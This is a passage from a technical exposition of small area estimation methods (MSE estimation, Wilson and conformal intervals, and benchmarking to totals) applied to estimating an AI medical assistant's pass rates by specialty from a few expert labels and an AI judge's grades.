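The hospital also has to estimate $\sigma^2$, and an error in $\hat\sigma^2$ gives the direct estimate the wrong weight. A small error in $\hat\sigma^2$ changes the weight by $d_i/(\sigma^2+d_i)^2$ times that error. The change in weight then multiplies the gap between the direct estimate and the prediction, which has variance $\sigma^2+d_i$. Squaring and averaging gives

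$$g_{3i} = \frac{d_i^2}{(\sigma^2+d_i)^3}\,\text{Var}(\hat\sigma^2).$$

The actual MSE is approximately $g_{1i}+g_{2i}+g_{3i}$, but the Prasad-Rao estimator counts the last term twice:

$$\text{mse}_i = g_{1i}(\hat\sigma^2) + g_{2i}(\hat\sigma^2) + 2g_{3i}(\hat\sigma^2).$$

The second $g_{3i}$ corrects a bias in the first term. $g_{1i}$ rises more and more slowly as $\sigma^2$ increases, so underestimating $\sigma^2$ lowers $g_{1i}$ by more than overestimating it by the same amount raises it. On average, $g_{1i}(\hat\sigma^2)$ is therefore too small. The shortfall is approximately half the magnitude of the second derivative of $g_{1i}$ times the variance of $\hat\sigma^2$. That derivative is $-2d_i^2/(\sigma^2+d_i)^3$, so the approximation equals $g_{3i}$.

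Suppose the hospital has fitted a regression with an intercept and one covariate to thirty specialties, each with ten labels and the same sampling variance $d$ as rare diseases. The variance of $\hat\sigma^2$ is then about $2(\sigma^2+d)^2/30$, so its standard error is 0.007, about twice the size of $\sigma^2$ itself, which is 0.0036. For a typical specialty, $g_1$ is 0.0031, and $g_2$ and $g_3$ are about 0.0013 each. The three terms add up to 0.0058, which gives a typical error of 0.076, compared with 0.056 from $g_1$ alone. The approximation assumes many domains and is rough when $\hat\sigma^2$ is this uncertain, but it shows that $g_1$ alone understates the error.

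### Jackknife, bootstrap and posterior variance

The jackknife replaces the algebra for $g_2$ and $g_3$ with repeated fitting. It leaves out each of the $m$ domains in turn and refits the model to the rest. With $(-l)$ marking a fit without domain $l$, and $\hat\theta_i$ here standing for the smoothed estimate, it computes

$$g_{1i} - \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^m\left(g_{1i}^{(-l)}-g_{1i}\right) + \frac{m-1}{m}\sum_{l=1}^m\left(\hat\theta_i^{(-l)}-\hat\theta_i\right)^2.$$

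The first sum corrects the bias in the leading term. The second measures how much the smoothed estimate depends on the estimated parameters.

The parametric bootstrap estimates the MSE by simulation. It draws artificial true means from the fitted regression, adds sampling error to make artificial direct estimates, fits the model to them, and compares the smoothed estimates with the artificial true means. The MSE estimate is the average squared error over many rounds. Pfeffermann and Ben-hur, in *Estimation of Randomization Mean Square Error in Small Area Estimation*, point out that resampling works for more general models than the formulas do. But the artificial means have variance $\hat\sigma^2$ around the regression instead of $\sigma^2$, so the bootstrap has the same bias in the leading term. According to Rao, Rubin-Bleuer and Estevao (2018), in *Measuring uncertainty associated with model-based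 small area estimators*, removing that bias typically takes a second bootstrap inside the first, and some of the corrected estimates can be negative.

A Bayesian analysis measures the uncertainty in each domain's mean by its posterior variance, which depends on the prior for $\sigma^2$, especially with few domains. Sen, Hirose and Lahiri (2025), in *Reconciliation of Bayes and empirical Bayes interval estimation*, describe a prior from 2005 that makes the posterior variance match the MSE closely on average. When all domains have the same sampling variance, this is the flat prior that Kawano and colleagues used for their models without a taxonomy. A prior that gives the right variance does not necessarily give the right interval. Sen and colleagues derive a different prior to make the posterior probability of certain intervals match their coverage, and it is proportional to $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+d)$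 when the sampling variances are equal.

All these methods rely on the model, but some of its assumptions matter less than others. Rao and Rao report that the Prasad-Rao estimator stays nearly unbiased when the domain effects are not normally distributed, if the evaluator estimates $\sigma^2$ by the simple method of averaging squared gaps minus sampling variances. This does not hold for Fay and Herriot's original estimator of $\sigma^2$. If the sampling errors are not normal either, a correct formula must include their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy their tails are. This matters in practice with ten pass-or-fail grades, because kurtosis is even harder to estimate than variance.

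A regression with the wrong form is a bigger problem. Rao and Rao cite a 2022 result for observed best prediction, the method that gives noisy domains more influence on the regression. A Prasad-Rao estimator adapted to this method remains approximately unbiased in that case, but only for the MSE averaged over possible covariate values. Estimating the MSE given the domains' actual covariates remains an open problem.

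### Model MSE and design MSE

These methods all estimate the model MSE, which averages over draws of the labels and over domains that are alike under the model. The design MSE keeps one domain's true mean fixed and averages only over draws of the labels. The two can be very different for rare diseases.

With known parameters, Pfeffermann and Ben-hur give the design MSE as

$$\text{MSE}_i^{\text{design}} = \gamma_i^2 d_i + (1-\gamma_i)^2(\theta_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2.$$

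The first part is the variance of the smoothed estimate, and the second is its squared bias. Suppose physicians would really pass 0.52 of the rare-disease answers. The prediction is 0.74, the weight on the direct estimate is 0.134 and the sampling variance is 0.0233, so the design MSE is

$$0.134^2 \times 0.0233 + 0.866^2 \times 0.22^2 = 0.0004 + 0.0363 = 0.0367.$$

The typical error is the square root, 0.19, compared with 0.056 according to the model MSE and 0.15 for the corrected estimate without smoothing. If the true rate is 0.52, smoothing has made the estimate worse while making it look almost three times as precise. The interval based on the model MSE, 0.60 to 0.82 here, would practically never contain the true rate, whichever ten answers the physicians graded.

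The table repeats the calculation for other true rates, with the sampling variance unchanged.

| True pass rate | Distance from prediction | Typical error, smoothed | Typical error, corrected only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 0.565 | 0.175 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

The two kinds of MSE agree on average. The squared distance between the true value and the prediction averages $\sigma^2$ across domains, and substituting $\sigma^2$ for it in the design MSE gives $\gamma_i d_i$, the leading term of the model MSE. In simulations by Pfeffermann and Ben-hur, the design MSEs of individual areas fluctuated around the model MSE, and a few areas whose true means were far from the regression had much larger values.

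Using the model MSE is still reasonable if rare diseases are a typical specialty. If the domain effects are normal with a standard deviation of 0.06, a true rate at least 0.22 below the prediction occurs in about one in 8,000 domains. An error of 0.19 would then be very unlikely, and 0.056 would fairly summarize what the hospital knows. But the hospital may have made rare diseases a separate domain because it suspected that the assistant handles them differently, in which case the spread among other specialties is a poor guide.

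The choice between model MSE and design MSE also depends on the decision. The model MSE is the right measure for judging how accurate thirty smoothed figures are as a set, but the design MSE matters more for deciding whether the assistant should answer questions about rare diseases. Rao and colleagues note that national statistical agencies often want the design MSE because they can compare it with the errors they publish for direct estimates.

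Kawano and colleagues also take a design-based approach, in which each domain mean is fixed and its interval should cover it over repeated draws. However, their coverage of 93 to 95 per cent on the leaderboard data is an average over 34 task types. It would still be 94 per cent if the intervals for one type never covered the truth and those for the other 33 did so 97 per cent of the time.

### Estimating the design MSE of one domain

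The design MSE depends on the distance between the domain's true mean and its prediction, and the hospital needs an error estimate precisely because it doesn't know the true mean. It can use the direct estimate instead, but sampling error inflates the squared gap by $d_i$ on average. Subtracting $d_i$ gives an unbiased estimate:

$$\gamma_i^2 d_i + (1-\gamma_i)^2\left[(\hat\theta_i - x_i^\top\beta)^2 - d_i\right].$$

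Here $\hat\theta_i$ is again the direct estimate. For rare diseases, the formula gives 0.019, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.14. This result depends almost entirely on one squared gap. If the ten labels had given a corrected estimate of 0.70, the formula would have returned −0.016, which is impossible for a squared error. The formula gives a negative value for any corrected estimate between about 0.59 and 0.89, and under the model this would happen in nearly two thirds of domains like this one.

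Rao and colleagues simulated 30 areas with a between-area variance of 1. They drew the true means once, then generated 100,000 sets of direct estimates around those fixed means. Six areas had a sampling variance of 2, and the other 24 had sampling variances between 0.2 and 0.6. In the six noisy areas, a version of the unbiased MSE estimator that allows for estimated parameters was negative in 46 per cent of draws. Its typical error was about two and a half times the MSE it was estimating.

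The model MSE was much more stable but was wrong for individual areas. In the six noisy areas, it differed from the design MSE by 52 per cent on average, and the resulting 95 per cent intervals contained the true means only 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent in the other 24 areas. The 68.5 per cent figure depends on how far the six true means happened to be from the regression, so another draw of those means would have given a different figure.

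One remedy is to use the model MSE whenever the unbiased estimate is negative. In the noisy areas, this produced a bias of 93 per cent, because it replaced the negative values but kept the large positive ones that had balanced them. Rao and colleagues instead recommend a weighted average of the two estimates, with weight $\gamma_i$ on the unbiased design estimate. In the less noisy areas, this reduced the bias from 26 to 8 per cent without making the estimate less stable. In the noisy areas, the bias fell from 52 to 34 per cent and coverage rose to 78 per cent, still far too low. For rare diseases, the weighted average gives a typical error of only 0.07, because the unbiased estimate has a weight of just 0.13.

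Pfeffermann and Ben-hur estimate the design MSE with a regression fitted to simulated data. They generate many artificial sets of true means from models close to the fitted one, draw repeated samples from each set, and calculate the design MSE for every artificial area. They then fit a regression that predicts this MSE from quantities an analyst can observe, such as the sampling variance and the gap between the smoothed estimate and the prediction, and apply it to the real data. With 30 areas, this was the most accurate overall of the methods they compared. With 250 areas, a simpler method that replaces the true mean with the smoothed estimate in the design MSE formula did best.

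That simpler method would be dangerous for rare diseases. The smoothed estimate is close to the prediction by construction, so the formula would give a bias near zero and a typical error of 0.03. The sampling variance for rare diseases is six and a half times the between-area variance, whereas in Pfeffermann and Ben-hur's experiment with 250 areas it was always smaller.

Rao and Rao describe a newer method by Stefan and Rao (2026) for models of individual labels. It randomly splits each domain's labels into two parts, using one to estimate the model's parameters and the other for the domain's estimate. The resulting estimate of the MSE doesn't rely on the model and has negligible bias even when the model is wrong. But an even split of ten labels would leave only five in each part.

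None of these methods can find evidence that ten labels don't contain. The hospital can, however, work out how wrong the prediction would have to be for smoothing to do harm. Setting the design MSE equal to $d_i$ shows that the smoothed estimate is more accurate as long as the true mean is within

$$\sqrt{d_i + 2\sigma^2}$$

of the prediction. For rare diseases, this distance is 0.175, so smoothing helps if the true pass rate is between about 0.565 and 0.915. A physician who knows the field may be able to say whether a rate below that range is plausible.

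### When the estimated variances are wrong

The calculations so far treat the sampling variance $d_i$ as known, but an estimate of it from ten labels can be far too low. If an AI judge is wrong on 10 per cent of a domain's answers, ten random labels have a 35 per cent chance of revealing no errors. The estimated variance is then zero and the interval around the corrected estimate shrinks to a single point, even though ten labels without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 26 per cent.

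Even when the estimated variance isn't zero, it can mislead, because a sample that includes too few of the judge's errors makes the corrected estimate too high and also makes it look more reliable. The judge wrongly passed three of the ten labelled rare-disease answers. If the physicians had drawn only one such answer, the corrected estimate would have been 0.72 instead of 0.52, and its sampling variance 0.010 instead of 0.023. Its weight in the smoothed estimate would have doubled to 0.26.

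Smoothing the variances across domains removes the zeros. A regression that predicts each domain's variance is more flexible than assuming that the judge's errors vary equally everywhere. Sen and colleagues fitted such a regression to US health survey data before estimating rates of diabetes, depression and other outcomes by state. Rao and Rao mention predicting the logarithm of the variance with random forests, a machine learning method that averages many decision trees. But smoothing underestimates the variance in any domain where the judge's errors vary unusually widely.

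A wrong variance formula can reduce interval coverage more than noise does. Zhang and Tuoto (2026), in *Conformal confidence intervals with an application to small area estimation*, simulated commuting rates in 164 Tuscan municipalities. With approximately unbiased variance estimates, 95 per cent intervals around the smoothed estimates contained the true rate between 86 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on how well the covariate predicted the rates. When the variances ignored the survey's complex sampling design, coverage fell to between 65 and 69 per cent. Someone evaluating an AI could make the same mistake by sampling whole conversations but treating each answer in them as if it had been sampled independently.

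The estimated between-domain variance can also be zero. In the example with thirty specialties, this would happen about a third of the time, even though true pass rates typically differ from their predictions by 0.06. The leading term of the MSE would then be zero too, but the other Prasad-Rao terms would still give an estimated typical error of 0.07, so they are most useful in this case.

Adjusted likelihood avoids an estimate of zero by multiplying the likelihood of $\sigma^2$ by a factor that equals zero when $\sigma^2$ is zero, which moves the maximum to a positive value. If the domains hardly differ, the estimate will tend to be too high and the model will smooth less than it could. Sen and colleagues tested intervals based on two such adjustments, with 15 areas and a between-area variance of 1. In the noisiest areas, where the sampling variance was 3, nominal 95 per cent intervals from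 one version contained the true mean 96 per cent of the time and were about a third shorter than direct intervals. Intervals from the other version contained it only 91 per cent of the time, rising to 93 per cent with 30 areas. These simulations used a correct model with known sampling variances and drew new true means each time, so they show how well the intervals work for domains on average.

### Intervals from a handful of labels

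Even for a direct estimate, the conventional interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side fails with very few labels. If physicians passed all ten answers in a domain, the estimated standard error would be zero and the interval would run from 1 to 1. The Wilson interval instead keeps every pass rate $p$ that is compatible with the observed share $\hat p$:

$$|\hat p-p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

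The standard error here depends on the candidate rate $p$ rather than the observed share, so it doesn't fall to zero when every item passes. Ten passes out of ten give an interval from 0.72 to 1, and five out of ten give 0.24 to 0.76.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compared many such intervals in simulations with fewer than 100 evaluated items, using both synthetic data and real AI test results. Arawjo recommends Wilson intervals for pass-or-fail averages. For bounded scores, Arawjo recommends a t interval calculated on the log-odds scale, which keeps the result within the possible range. Arawjo's software package, evalstats, selects these methods automatically and adapts them to estimates corrected for an AI judge's errors.

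The simulations are strong evidence against using ordinary bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed labels. In nearly every setting, these intervals contained the true value less often than their nominal rate. When Arawjo compared two systems on the same pass-or-fail items, no bootstrap method reached nominal coverage even with 100 items. Resampling cannot produce outcomes missing from the original sample, so if all ten observed items pass, every resample contains only passes. One variant, which adds a little random noise to the resampled scores, reached nominal coverage on non-binary scores, but its intervals became wider than necessary as samples grew.

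Calculating an interval from the judge's 500 grades avoids small samples, but that interval measures only how much the grades vary and ignores the judge's bias. For rare diseases, it would run from about 0.79 to 0.85. Arawjo shows that bias can remain a problem even when the judge agrees well with human raters. On five-point ratings, tests run on uncorrected judge scores produced the most false positives when common agreement measures were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because, when a judge has little random error, tests detect its remaining bias as if it were a real difference.

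Correcting for the judge's errors kept false positives close to the intended 5 per cent across thousands of simulated scenarios, provided people had labelled a random subset. For small samples, Arawjo stabilises the tuning coefficient by shrinking it towards a target, and allows for the coefficient's sampling error. The evalstats package reports no statistics with fewer than 15 labels. This cutoff is partly a judgment call, but Arawjo found that at about that size it was hardest to control false positives and still detect real differences. Evalstats would therefore give no result for rare diseases.

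Zhang and Tuoto's conformal intervals need no estimate of the sampling variance. They instead use the gaps between direct estimates and predictions in other domains to set their width. The method fits a regression to a random half of the domains, then calculates the absolute gap for each domain in the other half. Each domain in that second half gets an interval centred midway between its direct estimate and its prediction. The interval's width equals one of the largest gaps among the other domains in the second half, chosen according to the coverage required.

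The gap between the direct estimate and the prediction equals the true difference between the domain and its prediction plus the sampling error. Because the domain was picked at random from the second half, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the others, so the chance that it exceeds the chosen limit is known. Because the interval is centered on the midpoint between the direct estimate and the prediction, it contains the true mean when the true difference minus the sampling error stays within the same limit. If sampling errors are symmetric, the probability of staying within the limit is the same whether the error is added or subtracted. Coverage is then correct even if the regression is wrong.

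In the Tuscan simulations, conformal intervals covered the truth 95.1 per cent of the time, the nominal level, however well the covariate predicted the commuting rates. They were about 50 per cent wider than intervals around the smoothed estimates. With the covariate, the smoothed intervals had poor coverage because the regression was slightly wrong, although a significance test would not have rejected it. When Zhang and Tuoto removed the covariate, coverage was nearly correct, but most of the smoothed intervals became much wider.

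The table compares 95 per cent intervals for rare diseases. The conformal interval assumes at least forty specialties whose gaps have a standard deviation of 0.16, as the model implies here. The last column shows how often each interval would contain a true rate of 0.52 if the labels were drawn repeatedly. This calculation treats the interval's width and the prediction as fixed and the sampling errors as normally distributed.

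| Interval | Range | Coverage if the true rate is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected estimate | 0.22 to 0.82 | 95% |
| Smoothed estimate, leading term only | 0.60 to 0.82 | about 0% |
| Smoothed estimate, all Prasad-Rao terms | 0.54 to 0.88 | 11% |
| Conformal | 0.47 to 0.79 | 75% |

The conformal interval does much better than either smoothed interval because it gives the domain's own labels half the weight instead of an eighth. But its 75 per cent coverage is still well below 95 per cent, because the method guarantees coverage only on average over domains. It also gives all domains intervals of similar width, so general medicine would get little benefit from its 100 labels. And it needs many domains. With thirty specialties split evenly, the highest coverage it can guarantee with a finite interval is 93 per cent.

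## Benchmarking: making domain estimates agree with a trusted total

The hospital can also compare its domain estimates with the assistant's overall pass rate. General medicine makes up 60 per cent of the answers, cardiology 30 per cent and rare diseases 10 per cent. With these weights, the corrected estimates of 0.80, 0.76 and 0.52 average 0.760, but the smoothed estimates of 0.798, 0.766 and 0.711 average 0.780. If the hospital published the smoothed estimates with an overall figure of 0.76, its published figures would be inconsistent.

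Benchmarking means adjusting domain estimates until they agree with a trusted overall figure. Statistical offices often require this so that, for example, county unemployment figures add up to the national one. This sense of the word is unrelated to AI benchmarks, which are sets of test questions.

### Why smoothed estimates don't add up

Write $b_i$ for domain $i$'s share of all answers. Smoothing moves each direct estimate a fraction $1-\gamma_i$ of the way to its prediction, so the gap between the two averages is

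$$\sum_i b_i(\hat\theta_i - \hat\theta_i^{\text{S}}) = \sum_i b_i(1-\gamma_i)(\hat\theta_i - x_i^\top\beta).$$

This sum need not be zero. In the medical example it is −0.020, and nearly all of it comes from rare diseases, where smoothing raised the estimate by 0.19.

One reason to close the gap is credibility. Steorts and Ghosh (2013), in *On estimation of mean squared errors of benchmarked empirical Bayes estimators*, call agreement with the direct estimates "often a political necessity", because legislators have to be convinced that small area estimates are useful. The other reason, which Pfeffermann (2013) puts first in *New Important Developments in Small Area Estimation*, is protection against a wrong model. If the regression predicts too high a value in most domains, the smoothed estimates will also be too high on average. The overall direct estimate uses every label and no regression,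 so it doesn't share that error.

The protection a total offers depends on its source. Bell, Datta and Ghosh (2012), in *Benchmarking Small Area Estimators*, distinguish internal totals, which come from the same data as the domain estimates, from external ones, which come from another survey or a census. The hospital's 0.760 is internal because it uses the same 135 labels. Unlike an external total, an internal one adds no information and only changes how the existing information is used. If the model is right, forcing the estimates to agree with an internal total makes them less accurate.

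### Dividing the adjustment among the domains

A common method, ratio adjustment, multiplies every smoothed estimate by the same factor. With $t$ for the total, here expressed as an average, the adjusted estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i^{\text{S}}\cdot\frac{t}{\sum_j b_j\hat\theta_j^{\text{S}}}.$$

The factor in the example is 0.760/0.780, or about 0.975, which gives 0.778 for general medicine, 0.747 for cardiology and 0.693 for rare diseases.

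Ratio adjustment ignores how precise each estimate is. Suppose physicians graded all 3,000 general medicine answers and passed exactly 80 per cent. A factor of 0.975 would still change the correct figure of 0.80 to 0.78, so the adjusted estimate is no longer design-consistent. The results also depend on whether the method is applied to pass rates or failure rates. If the hospital instead scaled up the failure rates until they averaged 0.24, the pass rates would be 0.780, 0.745 and 0.685. A factor above one can also push a high pass rate past 100 per cent.

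Datta, Ghosh and colleagues (2009), in *Bayesian Benchmarking with Applications to Small Area Estimation*, derive a general adjustment that includes this one. They look for estimates $e_i$ that minimise the expected loss

$$\sum_i \phi_i\,E\left[(\theta_i-e_i)^2 \mid \text{data}\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i b_i e_i = t.$$

Each expected squared error splits into the posterior variance of $\theta_i$, which doesn't depend on $e_i$, and the squared distance between $e_i$ and the smoothed estimate. The problem is therefore to meet the total while moving the smoothed estimates as little as possible, with $\phi_i$ as the price of moving domain $i$. The solution is

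$$e_i = \hat\theta_i^{\text{S}} + \frac{b_i/\phi_i}{\sum_j b_j^2/\phi_j}\left(t-\sum_j b_j\hat\theta_j^{\text{S}}\right).$$

Setting $\phi_i = b_i$ shifts every domain's estimate by the same amount, and setting $\phi_i = b_i/\hat\theta_i^{\text{S}}$ gives ratio adjustment. Setting $\phi_i$ to the inverse of the smoothed estimate's model MSE weights the adjustment by error. Very precise estimates then hardly change, which preserves design consistency.

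| Domain | Corrected | Smoothed | Ratio | Same shift | Error-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | 0.800 | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.780 |
| Cardiology | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.747 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| Rare diseases | 0.520 | 0.711 | 0.693 | 0.691 | 0.699 |
| Weighted average | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |

The error-weighted adjustment changes the cardiology estimate most, although the rare diseases estimate has the larger error, because each domain's adjustment is proportional to its share of answers times its MSE. Rare diseases makes up a tenth of the answers, so changing its estimate does little to close the gap, and the method leaves it almost unchanged.

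All three methods leave rare diseases at about 0.70, far above its corrected estimate of 0.52. Suppose the corrected estimates were right in every domain. The total of 0.760 would then be right too, and the smoothed estimates for general medicine and cardiology would be within 0.006 of the truth. Error-weighted adjustment would lower both to 0.02 below the truth to offset the error in rare diseases, but would barely reduce that error. Adjusting to a correct total therefore does not make the domain estimates correct, and it can spread one domain's error to the others.

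### Matching the spread as well

Smoothed estimates also tend to be too close together. Each has moved towards its prediction, so as a group they vary less than the true means probably do. This matters if the hospital wants to know how many specialties fall below some minimum pass rate. Datta and colleagues therefore add a second constraint, which sets the weighted variance of the estimates to the value $H$ that the model expects for the true means. With $\phi_i$ proportional to $b_i$, the result is

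$$e_i = t + a\left(\hat\theta_i^{\text{S}} - \sum_j b_j\hat\theta_j^{\text{S}}\right), \qquad a^2 = \frac{H}{\sum_i b_i\left(\hat\theta_i^{\text{S}}-\sum_j b_j\hat\theta_j^{\text{S}}\right)^2}.$$

In the medical example, $a$ is about 1.5, and the estimates become 0.788, 0.739 and 0.656. The estimate for rare diseases falls much further than with the other methods because the formula stretches all the differences between domains by the same factor. It doesn't give more weight to the ten rare-disease labels, and it would also exaggerate a difference that came entirely from the regression. These estimates are better for questions about the whole set of domains than for questions about any one of them.

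### Estimators that agree by construction

Some estimators need no adjustment. Domain estimates from the pseudo-EBLUP of You and Rao, the design-weighted estimator for models of individual labels, always add up to a regression estimate of the overall total. *Small area benchmarked estimation under the basic unit level model* proposes several benchmarking procedures for such models when the labels cover a sizeable share of the population.

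For the Fay-Herriot model, Fuller, Qu and Wang (2008), in *Small area estimation under a restriction*, achieve agreement by adding one covariate, whose value in each domain is $b_i d_i$. To see why this works, note that $1-\gamma_i = d_i/(\sigma^2+d_i)$, so the gap equals

$$\sum_i b_i d_i\,\frac{\hat\theta_i - x_i^\top\hat\beta}{\sigma^2+d_i}.$$

Weighted least squares chooses the coefficients so that, for every covariate, the sum of covariate times residual divided by $\sigma^2+d_i$ is zero. If $b_i d_i$ is one of the covariates, its sum equals the gap, so the gap is zero. Estimates for thirty specialties of equal size and equal sampling variance would therefore agree with their internal total automatically, because $b_i d_i$ would be constant and the intercept is already a constant covariate.

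In simulations by Fuller and colleagues, adjusting the estimates afterwards reduced bias only slightly. Adding the extra covariate lowered the MSE when the original model was wrong and raised it very little when the model was right. Pfeffermann adds that the extra covariate protects against a missing one only if the two are sufficiently correlated. In AI evaluation, $b_i d_i$ is large in domains with many answers but few labels, so the extra covariate would help if the regression also predicts poorly in those domains.

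*Benchmarking Priors* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026) instead builds the total into a Bayesian prior, which gives zero probability to any set of domain means inconsistent with the total. Every draw from the posterior then agrees with the total, and the total also influences the regression coefficients.

Building in the total is harder when the model uses log-odds, as models of pass rates often do. If two equally large domains have pass rates of 0.5 and 0.9, their average is 0.70, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 0.75. Constraining the average log-odds would therefore produce the wrong overall rate. *Fully Bayesian Benchmarking for Small Area Models with Count Data* (Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extends the prior to such models by imposing the total on the original scale.

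### What agreement costs

Steorts and Ghosh work out how much an internal total adds to the MSE when every domain shifts by the same amount. The extra term is

$$g_4 = \sum_i b_i^2\,\frac{d_i^2}{\sigma^2+d_i},$$

minus a correction for having estimated the regression coefficients. This is the variance of the gap under the model, and every domain's MSE rises by the same amount. If no domain dominates the total, $g_4$ shrinks in proportion to the number of domains, so it is usually small in official surveys with dozens or hundreds of areas.

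The hospital has only three domains, and one contains 60 per cent of the answers. If we treat the regression as known, $g_4$ is 0.00065, nearly as large as the model MSE of 0.00078 for general medicine. The table shows the typical error under the model when the hospital uses the error-weighted adjustment.

| Domain | No adjustment | Total from the same 135 labels | Exactly known total |
|---|---|---|---|
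| General medicine | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.019 |
| Cardiology | 0.048 | 0.059 | 0.037 |
| Rare diseases | 0.056 | 0.058 | 0.054 |

Adjusting to the internal total makes every estimate worse. The error for general medicine then exceeds 0.032, the error of its corrected estimate, so it would be better to leave that estimate alone than to smooth and adjust it. An exactly known total would help general medicine and cardiology considerably but rare diseases hardly at all, because they make up only a tenth of the answers and so have little influence on the total.

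The internal total is too noisy to serve as a benchmark. Its standard error is 0.034, well above the 0.020 gap it is supposed to correct. Under the model, the average of the smoothed estimates has a typical error of 0.023, so it is more accurate than the total. The hospital could still prefer the total if it doubted the regression, since the total's accuracy does not depend on the model.

According to Bell and colleagues, forcing the domain estimates to agree with an external total from an independent sample improves them if the total's error variance is smaller than that of the model's own average, and worsens them if it is larger. Here, the model's average has an error variance of 0.00052. A separate random sample would need about 350 expert labels to match that without using the judge.

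A noisy total can still be useful if the estimates move only part of the way. With $V$ for the error variance of the model's average and $v_t$ for that of the independent total, the best adjustment closes a fraction

$$\frac{V}{V+v_t}$$

of the gap. If a separate sample of 350 answers also gave 0.760, the hospital should close half of the gap, which would give domain estimates of 0.789, 0.753 and 0.705. Datta and colleagues arrive at partial agreement by another route, charging a penalty $\lambda$ for missing the total. With error weights, setting $\lambda = 1/v_t$ gives the same answer.

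### When the model is wrong

*Benchmarking Priors* reports the strongest results in favour of benchmarking, from simulations in which the total was known exactly. The table gives the MSE for 40 areas, averaged over 500 repetitions, when the regression was correct and when it left out three covariates.

| Estimate | Correct regression | Three covariates missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.90 | 16.14 |
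| Smoothed | 7.60 | 8.88 |
| Smoothed, then adjusted | 7.25 | 8.34 |
| Total built into the prior | 7.47 | 7.23 |

When the covariates were missing, building the total into the prior lowered the MSE by 19 per cent compared with smoothing alone. The reduction was 17 per cent with 100 areas and 23 per cent with 20 areas.

But the fitted regression had no intercept, which probably exaggerates the benefit. Two of the missing covariates were nearly always positive and had sizeable coefficients, so omitting them tended to lower all the predictions. Benchmarking to a total corrects such an error very well, but an ordinary intercept would correct much of it using the direct estimates alone. The paper's other test supports this explanation. When the regression also included two irrelevant covariates with positive averages, which could partly replace an intercept, the gain over smoothing fell to between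 4 and 12 per cent.

### Poverty, crops and unemployment

The US Census Bureau uses benchmarking in its annual estimates of poverty among school-age children. It adjusts state estimates to match the national rate, and county estimates to match the state figures. The Department of Education has used school district estimates, adjusted to the state figures, to allocate funds under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001. An evaluator with a taxonomy of domains could similarly adjust the estimates for broad categories to match the overall figure, then adjust those for single domains to match their categories.

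Steorts and Ghosh analysed state poverty estimates for 1997. Benchmarking raised every state's rate by about 0.17 percentage points and its MSE by 0.025. Before benchmarking, the MSEs ranged from 0.91 to 5.92. Smoothing had changed the rates far more. In one state, the survey gave a rate of 25.16 per cent, smoothing lowered it to 21.38, and benchmarking raised it to 21.56. Steorts and Ghosh's bootstrap estimates of the MSE were negative for many states because the estimated between-state variance was zero, so they recommend the MSE formula instead.

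Estimates sometimes have to meet other requirements besides agreeing with a total. Rao and Rao describe work by Nandram, Cruze and Erciulescu (2023) on county crop totals in the United States. Each county's estimate had to be at least as large as its total in administrative records, and the sum of the estimates had to agree with a known target. Similarly, the number of failures that physicians have already confirmed in an AI system's domain would be a minimum for the number of failures in that domain.

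Totals are especially useful after a sudden change. A model that smooths figures over time adapts slowly because each month's estimate depends partly on earlier months. In 2006, Pfeffermann and Tiller added monthly totals to such a model and found that the adjusted estimates followed abrupt changes much faster. An evaluator who smooths monthly pass rates would face the same delay whenever the developer replaced the underlying AI model, and a reliable overall pass rate for the current month would shorten it.

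### The gap as a warning sign

Bell and colleagues note that a large gap between the smoothed average and the total may mean that the model has failed. The term $g_4$ is the variance of this gap when the model is right, so the gap can be judged against the square root of $g_4$. For the 1997 poverty estimates, that square root is 0.16 percentage points, so a gap of 0.17 is unremarkable.

In 1999, by contrast, the smoothed state rates in *Benchmarking Priors* average 14.76 per cent, 1.14 points below the national rate of 15.9. If the gap normally varied about as much as in 1997, this one is about seven times the typical size. Either the regression predicted too little poverty overall, or the state and national figures didn't measure quite the same thing. Benchmarking raised the estimate for every state, and by more in poorer states, but it can't show which explanation is right. The reported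 standard errors were also smaller for most states after benchmarking, but that gain depends on treating 15.9 as exact, although it too comes from a survey.

In the medical example, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.025 under the model, so the observed gap of 0.020 is not concerning. But this test can miss large errors. If the regression overstated every pass rate by 0.10, the expected gap would be only 0.041, because the smoothed estimate for general medicine depends mostly on its own labels. If the regression were 0.22 too high for rare diseases alone, the expected gap would be 0.019, and the hospital would probably miss the error if it looked only at the total.

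A small gap isn't proof of a good model either, since errors in opposite directions cancel. When the estimates agree with an internal total by construction, the gap is zero however wrong the model is. The hospital should therefore calculate the gap before adjusting the estimates, and publish it with the adjusted figures.

### What could serve as a total for an AI system

The evidence for benchmarking to a total comes from government surveys and simulations. To use the method on an AI system, an evaluator would need an overall figure that measures the same thing as her domain estimates and is more accurate than their average.

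A large random audit is the most obvious source of a trusted total. Kawano and colleagues cite Pinterest's estimates of policy violations, which come from daily random samples, and a month of such samples could give a precise overall rate. But if the auditors record each item's domain, their labels are more useful in the domain estimates than in a total. A random audit of 350 answers from the medical assistant would include about 35 on rare diseases. Adding these to the existing ten would reduce the typical error of the smoothed rare-disease estimate from 0.056 to about 0.046, whereas even an exactly known total would only reduce it to 0.054. The audit is worth using as a total when the evaluator receives only its overall result, for instance because privacy rules prevent her from seeing individual labels.

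A developer's published score could also serve as the trusted total on a public test. Suppose the developer reports a system's accuracy on all the questions but not by topic. An outside evaluator who has run only a sample of questions in each topic could adjust her topic estimates to agree with that score, provided she used the same prompts, settings and grading rules as the developer.

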